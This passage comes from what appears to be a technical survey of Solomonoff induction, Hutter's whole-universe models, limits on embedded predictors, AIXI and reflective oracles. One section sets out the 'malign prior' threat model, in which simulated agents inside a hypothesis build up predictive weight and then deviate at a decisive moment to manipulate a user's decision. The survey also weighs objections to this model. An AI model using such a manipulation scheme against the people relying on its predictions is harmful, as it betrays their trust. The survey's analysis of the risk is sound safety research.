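The predictors described so far look for regularities in one stream of symbols, and none contains a program for the universe. Participants on the forum LessWrong discussed whether the ideal method needs anything more, under an interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman. One asked why the universe should have a short program, instead of one whose length grows with the number of atoms, and whether Solomonoff induction would still work if it didn't. Another found the question strange, saying that people normally apply the method to a sensory stream, or to some preprocessed abstraction from it, so the length of the universe's program doesn't matter.

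The questioner replied that an advanced machine would eventually observe a large part of the universe, and that its stream should then be about as complex as the universe itself. The other participant doubted this, since the universe may be far larger than anything the machine will ever see. Somebody else then asked whether one could describe any piece of the world as "the universe, plus the location of what I care about", but added that the location might be very complex. Written out, the suggestion is

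K(stream) ≤ K(universe) + K(location program) + constant

This is the preprocessing inequality again. The raw source is the universe, and the rule is a location program that picks out the observer's data.

The inequality shows that the amount of data is a poor guide to complexity. If a universe has a 1,000-bit program, an observer who records all of it receives a stream that also has a program of about 1,000 bits, however long the stream is. The sceptical participant was right that the theorems require only a program for the stream. A short program for the universe would help, as the questioner said, but only if the location program is also short.

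### Larger worlds and weaker predictions

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, examines what we lose when theories postulate ever larger worlds. A small child sees itself as the centre of the world. The geocentric model puts the Earth there instead and makes the child one person among billions. The heliocentric model makes the Earth one of eight planets, and modern cosmology makes the Sun one of more than 10^22 stars. Each step leaves a new question open, such as why we find ourselves on this planet or near this star. The larger models have been worth adopting so far because they came to predict far more than they left open.

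The trade-off gets worse when a theory contains many universes. The physicist Lee Smolin suggested that every black hole produces a new universe with different properties. His idea would explain why a universe like ours exists, but nobody could use it to work out our universe's properties without first specifying which universe is ours.

Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in 1997 and proposed a multiverse that contains every computable universe. One short program can generate them all by running every possible program. It runs one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so a program that never finishes does not hold up the others. If our universe is computable, the multiverse includes it. But to predict anything, we have to know which program generates our universe, and finding it is as hard as discovering the laws of physics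 in the usual way.

Hutter's extreme case is a world he calls All-a-Carte, which consists of the whole numbers in binary, written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and so on). Every finite string of bits occurs in it, including a complete record of our universe up to any moment. But it can't be used to predict anything. If an observer's data so far are 1011, that string occurs inside both 10110 and 10111, so the next bit could be either 0 or 1.

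### Minimising two lengths together

Hutter's remedy is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. He treats everything an observer experiences as one growing string of bits, such as the file from a video camera. A complete theory then has two parts. A whole-universe model prints the history of the universe in some encoding, and a location program reads that history and prints the observer's string. Among all pairs that reproduce the past observations exactly, Hutter selects the one with the smallest value of

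length(whole-universe model) + length(location program)

To make a forecast, one lets the chosen pair run on past the present.

Minimising either length alone would give absurd results. All-a-Carte has a very short program and would beat every serious theory if the length of the location program were ignored. If only the location program counted, the best universe would consist only of the observer's own data, which the location program would just have to copy.

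The table gives Hutter's comparison of four theories. (String theory has extra dimensions, and a compactification is a way of curling them up.)

| Theory | Program without the observer | What one must add to predict | Combined length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model of particle physics, with gravity | Moderate | About 20 constants and the observer's location | Short |
| String theory | Moderate | The right compactification and the observer's location | Probably similar |
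| All computable universes | Shorter | A program for our universe and the observer's location | Longer than the best ordinary theory by a constant |
| All-a-Carte | Shortest | A record of the whole universe | By far the longest |

Schmidhuber's multiverse is a borderline case. It predicts nothing by itself, but adding an ordinary theory to it gives a result almost as good as that theory alone.

Hutter guesses that a working program for the standard model with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that (16,000 bits). In the LessWrong discussion, one participant mentions that Yudkowsky had suggested 500 bits, without much supporting argument. Nobody has measured the actual length, and Hutter calls his own estimate a rule of thumb.

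Hutter also argues that a shorter theory is more likely to be true. If our universe's program was picked by coin flips, like the programs in Solomonoff's mixture, and a 10-bit and a 15-bit program both fit everything observed so far, we are 32 times as likely to be in the universe with the shorter program. The argument depends on this random choice, which no observation could confirm. To keep his proof simple, Hutter considers only observers who see their entire universe, so the proof leaves out the location program.

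The selected pair is also a single program for the observer's stream, so Solomonoff's mixture already includes it. Unlike Hutter's rule, the mixture also keeps all the other programs, weighted by length. Some of them may predict the stream without modelling any universe.

### Theories that leave things out or get them wrong

No actual theory reproduces everything that an observer has seen. The heliocentric model is silent about the positions of cars, and even for planets its forecasts are slightly off. Hutter therefore adds a third length, for a table of all the bits that a theory omits or gets wrong:

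length(model) + length(table of corrections) + length(location program)

When comparing two theories, one can leave out any bits that neither predicts, since they add the same amount to both totals.

Hutter applies this to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky as seen from the Earth, so its location program is simple. The heliocentric model needs an extra conversion from positions around the Sun to positions in the sky. Suppose, with invented figures, that the geocentric model takes 4,000 bits, the heliocentric model 2,500, and the conversion 700. The heliocentric model then has an 800-bit advantage even if both fit the tables equally well. If it is also more accurate, it needs a shorter table of corrections and its advantage grows.

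The rule can thus compare theories that cover very different things, but only for a fixed set of observations. Given only a few rough sightings of the Moon, it might favour the geocentric model because that model's conversion is simpler. Over centuries of precise records, the corrections that the geocentric model needs outweigh this advantage.

For theories that give probabilities, the code length of the observations takes the place of the table. If a theory gives the observations a total probability P, one can encode them in about log₂(1/P) bits, by the arithmetic coding described in the previous section. The total to minimise becomes

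length(model) + length(location program) + log₂(1/P)

### What an address costs

Picking one item out of N takes about log₂ N bits. Hutter suggests listing all the stars that have ever existed by date of formation. With about 3 × 10^22 stars, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, so the complete address is 111 bits long.

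These 111 bits are useful only to a program that can already recognise stars, planets and people in a raw record of particles. Such a program may be much longer than the address. Specifying a place and a time directly avoids most of this recognition. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so specifying one takes 266 bits. Specifying one nanosecond in the 14 billion years since the Big Bang takes another 89.

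The location program then has to turn what happens at that place into the observer's data. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that the program can use any computation to extract the data, not just copy part of the universe's record. For a camera, this means describing how the charge on the sensor becomes the numbers in a file. Nobody has written such a program for a record of the whole universe.

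Even so, a location program can make a description much shorter. Leuenberger cites an estimate that a human brain can hold on the order of a petabyte, or 8 × 10^15 bits. A random brain state would take about that many bits to describe. Assuming that the laws of physics are deterministic, Leuenberger argues that the shortest description of the brain state of a person who has actually lived is the program of the universe plus an extraction program, and that the two together are orders of magnitude shorter.

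In All-a-Carte, a world that contains everything, the address of almost any data takes about as many bits as the data themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so an addressing scheme can save more than 10 bits for at most about one string in a thousand.

### Random events

Quantum theory, as most physicists understand it, gives only probabilities for some events. Suppose an atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within a minute, and the observer sees whether it does. Either result halves P, so it adds one bit to the total length, and a thousand such observations add a thousand bits.

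Events that leave no trace in the observer's data add nothing to the description length, because P is a sum over all the ways they might have turned out. This matters greatly for the questioner's worry about the number of atoms. A program that prints one definite history of a universe with random events must contain the result of every event, even those in distant galaxies. At one random bit per atom, that would be 10^80 bits. A program that gives probabilities contains only the laws, and the only random results that require extra bits are those that reach the observer's stream. The same applies to irregularities in the early universe, if a theory treats them as random.

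A theory in which every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe, does not avoid this added length. Such a theory can be deterministic and have a short program, but the location program must then specify the observer's branch, which takes one bit for each fair random event the observer has seen.

Schmidhuber's solution is to suppose that the apparent randomness comes from a short program that nobody has found. Hutter illustrates this with the binary digits of π, which look like coin flips. A theory that treats them as coin flips needs one bit for each digit, while a theory that identifies them as the digits of π needs only the program that computes them. If that program is 200 bits long, the second theory becomes the better one after about 200 digits. If quantum events had such a program, physicists could in principle predict every decay, but no experiment has found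 any sign of one.

### An hour of camera data

The webcam in Yudkowsky's dialogue produces about 4 billion bits a second, or 14 trillion an hour. The table compares this output with the lengths above. The sensor-reading entry is a deliberately generous guess of one megabyte. The noise entry is calculated as if one of each pixel's 32 bits were random in every frame.

| What one has to describe | Bits |
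|---|---|
| A person, by star, planet and place in the population | 111 |
| One atom out of 10^80 | 266 |
| One atom and one nanosecond | 355 |
| The laws of physics, on Hutter's estimates | 16,000 to 160,000 |
| How to read the camera's sensor | 8 million |
| An hour of noise | 448 billion |
| An hour of raw data | 14 trillion |

With these figures, the laws, the address and the sensor together take about 8 million bits to describe, less than a millionth of the hour's data. The length of the atom's address is too small to matter, and even if the guess for the sensor were a thousand times too low, the description would still be far shorter than the recording.

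The noise is by far the largest item after the raw data, but any exact description of the recording has to include the random bits, even one that models only the room. The noise therefore does not put a whole-universe model at a particular disadvantage. It also does not affect the mixture's regret bound, since it raises the total loss of the mixture and of the true source alike.

If the laws of physics are about as short as Hutter thinks, the obstacles to using whole-universe models are therefore finding the right pair of programs and then running it, not description length. Neither the inequality nor Hutter's rule accounts for computing time.

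### Agents inside a hypothesis

If one of the shortest explanations of a stream is a program for a whole universe, that universe may have inhabitants. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such inhabitants could manipulate the ideal predictor. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument in more detail.

Xu considers four kinds of program that could predict what a certain person will type next. They simulate either the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, our universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The program that simulates our universe may be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, because the early universe was probably easier to describe than the present Earth and running time doesn't count. The program that simulates a different universe may be shorter still if that universe has simpler laws.

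The argument then goes as follows:

1. Very short programs generate universes in which intelligent life could evolve. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule.
2. Some of the inhabitants have goals and gradually take control of much of their universe.
3. They realise that a short location program could read bits from their universe, for example from one cell at regular intervals, and that this gives them some weight in Solomonoff's mixture.
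4. They work out where in other universes somebody is using the mixture to make an important decision, and write that person's stream into the cells that a short location program would read.
5. Their program has now predicted the stream correctly and has kept its weight. At the decisive moment, they write whatever would lead the person to act as they wish.

A program for a whole universe can predict correctly and then deviate without containing an explicit switch. The deviation follows from decisions that the universe's inhabitants make, and those decisions follow from its laws. In the first section's toy example, the program that printed 1111 and then only 0s had to contain the switch, which made it longer than one that just predicted correctly.

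Xu puts the length of such a program at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits: 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square and 2 for the readout. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The estimate is fragile because it uses the shortest of several versions of the rule; those in other programming languages take 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Also, nobody knows whether any starting pattern that small would lead to intelligent life.

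### Where the agents could save bits

The ordinary explanation of a camera's stream is our physics plus a program that locates the camera. To compete with it, the agents' program must offset the bits needed to describe their own universe. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reduces the question to whether specifying the laws of the agents' universe takes more bits than locating one particular predictor in ours.

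The agents can specify the camera's location in fewer bits because they choose from a shorter list. An ordinary location program has to pick out the camera from every place where bits could be read, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The agents consider only streams that will affect a decision they care about. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all the others, the agents gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

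That saving alone would not offset the 128 bits needed to specify a universe, so the outcome depends on how much more the agents save on the location program. If an observer's location took only Hutter's 111 bits, the two savings together would come to at most about 150 bits, and the contest would be close. If describing how to read the camera took 8 million bits, and the agents could work this out for themselves, they would win easily. The length of the location program is the least certain of all the figures above.

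A short program may be able to identify "the data that somebody is using for an important decision" without simulating a civilisation that works it out, which would count against the agents. Wyeth notes that if one could write down a definition of intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that definition to point to the predictor in our own universe. The agents therefore have an advantage only if intelligence is easier to evolve than to specify.

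Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gives a version that avoids the extra bits needed to specify a second set of laws. In it, the agents live under the same laws as we do, in a universe that started differently, and build a trillion physical copies of our planet. Each copy is a place in a universe, so its address takes about as many bits as the real planet's. Together, the copies would then have about a trillion times the weight of the original. This requires that civilisations like ours often go on to build such copies, and there is no evidence for or against that.

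### Whether the agents could find out enough

Even with enough weight, the agents would have to know which parts of their universe the location program reads. They can't observe this, because the program's output doesn't affect their world. Xu answers that they could write to many simple locations at once. He also considers the objection that the simplest readouts begin at the start of time, long before any agents exist. But a camera's stream also begins late, so an ordinary location program has to specify a late starting point too.

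In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out a more basic difficulty. No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anybody who uses it. They can influence the mixture, but they can't calculate what to do with that influence. They can only simulate users of some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the agents would have little weight in it.

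The agents' universe also ends up simulating itself, because it has to simulate another universe in which a predictor runs many programs, including the agents' universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment is already in their past.

A commenter replies that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust without building a second government with ten more experts. But nostalgebraist thinks such an approximation may fail badly when the thing approximated contains the approximator, since a small error could change the result completely. Neither of them proves their claim. Agents that can only guess at a predictor's behaviour would presumably succeed less often, but even rare success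 might be enough if they gained enough bits elsewhere.

### What the error bound allows

The bound on total error still holds if some programs in the mixture contain agents. Suppose that our physics and the location program together take 16,000 bits and determine the stream. The total error is then at most about 11,000, ignoring the constant, so the agents could make the mixture favour the wrong bit at most about 22,000 times in all of history. Any program that predicts a wrong bit also loses its weight as soon as the true bit arrives.

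The bound is reassuring on average but not for any particular decision, because it does not limit when the errors happen. Agents who care about one forecast can predict correctly for a thousand years and deviate once. Wyeth argues that their influence should nevertheless decline. A program that deviates at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and moments with short descriptions become rarer over time because there are only so many of them. But the decline is slow, and fear of interference could affect the predictor for many years.

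Wyeth originally rejected the whole argument but now thinks it is not obviously flawed. The ideal predictor has no built-in assumption that it is a computer or attached to one. Without that assumption, it is a surprising coincidence that its data come from a camera wired to a predictor rather than from a cloud of dust, and a hypothesis in which agents seek out predictors would explain the coincidence. But the agents would need a simple universe, early life, plenty of computing power and a strong interest in affecting other universes. Wyeth guesses that the mixture "probably isn't malign" in practice.

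Others think the argument has little to do with Solomonoff induction as such. Matolcsi (2024) holds in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about the mixture. Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point in a review posted under Xu's essay. She thinks the danger arises for any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. Such hypotheses need rules that connect the world to the observations, which the location program supplies, and the agents gain their advantage by needing simpler rules. In her view, a reliable defence would probably have to give up hypotheses of this form.

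## Running a universe model from inside the universe

Hutter's rule forecasts by running a universe program and a location program past the present. Suppose a computer already has the right pair, with the correct laws of physics and a correct rule for reading its own camera, and has to predict what the camera will record. The computer and the camera are both part of the universe that the universe program describes, so the computer is an embedded predictor.

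There are four obstacles to running a universe model from inside the universe. The simulation may need too much computation, and this is the only obstacle a faster computer would help with. We may not know the simulation's exact starting state. The forecast may change what the camera sees. Finally, the ideal predictor is not one of its own hypotheses, so its guarantee does not cover a world that contains it.

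### The cost of a full simulation

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. The limit on operations comes from Margolus and Levitin's theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

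For the whole universe, Lloyd assumed a density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre, an age of about 10 billion years and a radius equal to the distance light travels in that time. His number of bits is the amount of information all this matter could store if it turned into radiation, its most disordered state. If gravity can store information too, the figure rises to about 10^120 bits, but Lloyd cautions that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. The estimates are rough because they ignore factors such as 2π. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that man-made computers had performed no more than 2 × 10^31 operations in total by about 2001.

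The same figures are also a lower limit on the work needed to simulate the universe directly on a quantum computer. A computer inside the universe has only part of the universe's energy, so it must run more slowly than the universe it simulates. With one hundred-billionth of the energy, it would need at least 100 billion seconds, or about 3,200 years, for each simulated second. It would also run out of memory, because registering 10^90 bits takes every particle in the universe.

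The computer could try to simulate less. No influence travels faster than light, so what the camera records over the next second depends only on what is now within 300,000 kilometres of it. That region contains the Earth but not the Moon. A one-kilogram computer working at the physical limit would still need at least 6 × 10^24 seconds to simulate the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kilograms for that one second, which is about 14 million times the present age of the universe.

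Lloyd's figures concern simulations that follow every change in a system. Astronomers predict eclipses from a few positions and speeds, without following any particles, and similar shortcuts may exist for much of what a camera sees. The figures do rule out an exact, step-by-step simulation of the whole universe by a part of it. They also rule out finding the universe's program by trying every candidate. Running every 400-bit program for one step would take more than Lloyd's 10^120 operations, and Hutter's lower estimate for the laws of physics is 16,000 bits.

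### A starting state that nobody can measure exactly

Correct laws give a correct forecast only from the correct starting state, and in a chaotic system, small errors in that state grow exponentially. A simple example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1. At each step it doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, then shows a white card if the result is at least 1/2 and a black card otherwise. If the true starting value is 0.300001 and the computer has measured it as 0.300000, the error doubles with each step until the predicted cards no longer reliably match the real ones.

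| Step | Computer's value | True value | Error | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 | Both black |
| 5 | 0.600000 | 0.600032 | 0.000032 | Both white |
| 10 | 0.200000 | 0.201024 | 0.001024 | Both black |
| 15 | 0.400000 | 0.432768 | 0.032768 | Both black |
| 18 | 0.200000 | 0.462144 | 0.262144 | Both black |
| 19 | 0.400000 | 0.924288 | 0.524288 | Black forecast, white shown |

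The forecasts are right through step 18 and wrong at step 19. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the correct forecasts by only about ten steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Doubling a number in binary moves its digits one place to the left, so the cards show the binary digits of the starting value. If that value is random, the cards are as unpredictable as fair coin flips to anyone watching, even someone who knows the machine's rule. If a short program can compute the value, as with 0.3, a short program can also predict every card.

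Solomonoff induction's regret stays small in both cases. Unknown initial conditions therefore limit the accuracy of any forecast but don't invalidate the theorems. A reader of the universe's full state, like the imaginary one in the first section, would not have this problem.

An embedded predictor cannot become such a reader by measuring more carefully. Light that will enter the lens one second from now is still 300,000 kilometres away, and no signal about it can reach the computer before the light does. So even with perfect instruments and no chaos, the predictor may be unable to predict some of what the camera is about to record.

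### A lamp that contradicts the forecast

Now remove both obstacles, so that the computer is fast enough and has the exact starting state. Point its camera at a lamp, and let a wire connect the lamp to the computer's display so that the lamp follows two rules:

- If the display reads "on", the lamp stays off.
- If the display reads "off", the lamp lights up.

The laws of this world are simple and known, yet the computer can't display a correct forecast. An outside observer whose forecasts don't affect the lamp can predict the lamp's state every time by reading the display.

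A forecast that affects the world can still be correct. If the lamp's probability of lighting varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct. Suppose the display shows a probability p and the lamp then lights with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 is correct because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The contrary lamp has no correct forecast because its response jumps from one extreme to the other.

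Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that every predictor has some question it cannot be sure of answering, even without special wiring like the lamp's. Wolpert describes a device by two functions of the complete history of the universe, u. The setup X(u) is how the device is configured, including the question it is asked. The conclusion Y(u) is the device's final answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees the answer "yes" when Γ(u) = γ and "no" otherwise.

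Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves in two lines that a device inside the universe cannot correctly answer every question about it. Suppose the device is asked whether its answer to this same question is "no". If it answers "yes", the correct answer is "no", and vice versa.

The question can also be about the universe's future. Suppose the universe is classical and deterministic. Let S be the set of noon states that follow, by the laws of physics, from all the possible 11 o'clock states with "yes" on the device's display. At 10 o'clock, we ask the device whether the noon state will lie outside S. Either answer will be wrong, because the noon state will lie inside S if the device answers "yes" and outside S if it answers "no".

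This result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum randomness or limits on computing power. It holds even if somebody programs the correct answer into the device in advance. Adding a second device to handle the first one's bad question doesn't solve the problem, because the pair counts as a single device with its own bad question.

But Wolpert also notes that such limits often do not matter in practice, since nobody needs a device that answers every possible question. For any single quantity, there is a device that infers it. The theorem therefore does not rule out a computer that correctly predicts tomorrow's weather, or nearly everything its camera will see.

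By a second theorem, two devices can't both infer each other if people can set them up independently, meaning that no setup of one prevents any setup of the other. For example, suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. A predictor can therefore fail even if it never forecasts itself, when it has to predict an equally good predictor.

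### The ideal predictor is missing from its own list

Solomonoff induction averages over sources that a program can compute or at least approximate from below. Its own predictions are only limit-computable, so they belong to neither group. This causes no problem as long as the predictor is outside the world it predicts. But if the contrary lamp lights exactly when the ideal predictor assigns light a probability of 1/2 or less, no program generates the resulting sequence, so the error bound does not apply.

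The regret bound still holds here, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions. The ideal predictor gives the true outcome a probability of at most 1/2 at each step, so its log loss over a million steps is at least a million bits. A computable predictor with a 100-bit program can do at most 100 bits better, so its loss is at least 999,900 bits. The ideal predictor does nearly as well as every computable method on this sequence only because none of them does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

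Adding stronger hypotheses recreates the problem at a higher level. One could give every program an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will halt. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that these stronger programs still cannot compute the best mixture over themselves. The same happens with any oracle whose answers are fixed.

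Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for every physical source, which would mean the problem does not arise in the real universe. A finite quantum system has a finite description, quantum computers can simulate local quantum systems, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers. A region with limited size and energy also has limited entropy. Özkural adds that a machine able to go beyond ordinary computation would need infinite entropy and energy.

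If that is right, no ideal predictor will ever exist inside our universe, and a world that contains only real predictors can be computable. But the argument from entropy is weak. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number has an entropy of at most one bit per flip, yet no program computes its probabilities. Özkural's case depends instead on physics having only computable constants and laws, which is the assumption at issue.

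This obstacle matters for the theory even if it never arises physically. Researchers would like a standard for predictors that share a world with other predictors, and an ideal predictor that must be the only one of its kind in the world is a poor standard for them.

### From physical states to camera data

AIXI has a related limitation. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's observations and rewards. The program may describe a computer in the room down to the last transistor, but nothing in the formalism identifies that computer with the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not think the game is simulating them. Critics call this limitation "Solomonoff Cartesianism",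 after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

In the standard example, an AIXI agent that has learned a great deal about physics considers dropping an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. It can predict the broken casing and scattered parts. But its hypotheses are about further observations, so it compares possible later observations instead of predicting that there will be none. For the same reason, it may not understand why better hardware would improve its reasoning or why damage would make it worse.

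One could add programs that stop. The critics reply that a stopping instruction makes a program longer, and that an agent still receiving data has never observed its own stream ending. This reply is less convincing for a universe program with a location program attached. If the location program reads charges from a sensor, it may have nothing to read once the sensor is gone, and would need extra instructions to keep printing. Which version is shorter depends on details that nobody has worked out.

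The critics want bridge rules, which connect physical states to observations. Suppose a technician plans to replace the colour camera with a black-and-white one at noon. A correct model of physics would predict the movements of the technician's hands and the charges in the new sensor. The computer also has to predict that its stream will contain shades of grey after noon. A bridge rule that refers to the old sensor will fail, but one that refers to whatever device feeds the computer's input will keep working.

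A location program is a bridge rule for inputs, so Solomonoff's mixture already contains hypotheses with such rules. But the mixture does not treat the predictor's own calculations as physical events. An embedded agent also needs to connect its calculations to physical events, because an anvil or a loose wire can affect its reasoning as well as its camera.

### Putting the agent's actions into the stream

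A direct way to place AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions along with its percepts (observations and rewards). Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as given and predicts only percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then plans with the result.

As a result, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicts the action the agent took, even though the agent chose that action itself.

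However, the agent does not draw its actions from the mixture, and they are harder to compute than any hypothesis in it. The true history may therefore lie outside the agent's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee for the action sequence, so they examined the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test world is about as simple as possible, since each percept repeats the action before it. The history is a doubled sequence like those in the second section, and for some sequences of actions joint AIXI fails as the unnormalised mixture does. If it gave the correct percept probability 0.9 at infinitely many steps, the product of its probabilities for the correct percepts would shrink to zero. AIXI's own mixture takes the actions as given and does not fail in this way.

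As with selected bits, normalising the mixture solves the problem for deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this result extends to random worlds, but they doubt it does. They also leave open how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions, since it may never choose the sequences that cause the failure. They have proved that one natural design lacks a guarantee, but the agent might still do well.

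### An oracle that can toss a coin

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which lets a predictor belong to its own set of hypotheses. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output a 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, and may return either at random if it is exactly p.

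The contrary lamp shows why this works. The lamp is a program that queries whether its probability of lighting is above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer.

- If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would say "yes" and the lamp would never light.
- If it were below 1/2, the oracle would say "no" and the lamp would always light.
- If it is exactly 1/2, the oracle can say "yes" half the time, and the lamp then lights half the time.

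Only the last case is consistent, so the correct forecast is 1/2. This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because nobody gets a guaranteed yes-or-no answer. The result depends on the oracle making a fresh random choice for each question, because a lamp with access to the predictor's own random answer would still do the opposite.

Some programs run forever without producing an output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the rest, so every program with access to it defines complete probabilities. The best mixture over all these programs is then also one of them. A predictor that uses this mixture has the usual regret bound against every program with the same oracle, including programs that contain copies of the predictor.

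Kusum uses this to improve on the results for selected bits. Suppose a rule predicts the even bits of a sequence and ignores the odd ones. We can build a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. The predictor and the hypothesis have the same loss on the odd bits, so the regret comes entirely from the even bits. If the rule is always right and takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most about 100 bits plus a constant.

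This proof fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because a hypothesis that copies the mixture's forecasts is too hard to compute to be in the mixture. The reflective version also handles random labels. If somebody mislabels each film with probability 5 per cent, the rule need only give the correct label a probability of 0.95. Kusum proves that the predictions are certain to approach the right probabilities in the long run, however the films arise. More generally, if the rule gives only a range for each probability, the predictions approach that range.

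### Predictors that predict each other

Reflective oracles also help with a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player in a repeated game can learn to predict its opponents if it gives their actual strategies some probability from the start, a condition economists call a grain of truth. But if all players plan optimally, each one's hypotheses must include strategies that depend on the others' hypotheses.

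*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. In a repeated game with known rules, players with such beliefs eventually play a near-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If the rules are unknown, the proof requires the players to use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true.

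In matching pennies, for example, Alice wins if two coins show the same side and Bob wins if they differ. A player who could predict the other's move with certainty would always win, so at most one of them can do so. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time, and each can correctly predict the other's probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that random play emerges, because a Bayesian player has no built-in reason to randomise.

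The same construction helps the agent from the third section, whose mixture has to include a correct predictor of its own returns. Kim and Lee meet this condition by giving the agent a reflective oracle and letting it break ties between actions at random.

None of these ideals can run on a real computer. A reflective oracle can be limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictions. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than anything proved for exact AIXI, which may be harder to compute. They also call the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. Reflective oracles bring the predictor into its own set of hypotheses, but they don't reduce the computation that simulation requires or help measure the starting state.

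### An agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which combines an environment with the agent's own policy. Such a universe generates the stream of the agent's actions and percepts, and it need not include anything that the agent never encounters. The agent has to learn its own behaviour from evidence, as it does everything else.

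If the hypotheses include the true universe (the grain-of-truth condition), the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents keep learning and changing. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition with a set of hypotheses that covers all computable universes and uses a reflective oracle for the agents inside them.

Predicting actions and percepts together lets the agent learn about others from its own choices. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that sees no link between its choice and the other's will defect, because this earns more whatever the other does. But if the agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.9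 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7.

A preference for short programs makes such beliefs natural. Two unrelated agents with 1,000-bit programs take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. They also prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents come to play what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs.

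The case for cooperative equilibria depends on evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Under the more orthodox causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself. The predictions converge whichever theory is right.

This agent's mixture covers all computable universes, so no computer can run it exactly. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and percepts with a single model. But the proofs require exact Bayesian updating over hypotheses that include the true universe, and a trained network with a fixed amount of computation meets neither condition.

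## Predictors with a limit on computing time

A real predictor must finish each forecast before the next symbol arrives. MC-AIXI-CTW does this by replacing programs with context trees, but other researchers have tried to keep the search over programs and limit its computing time.

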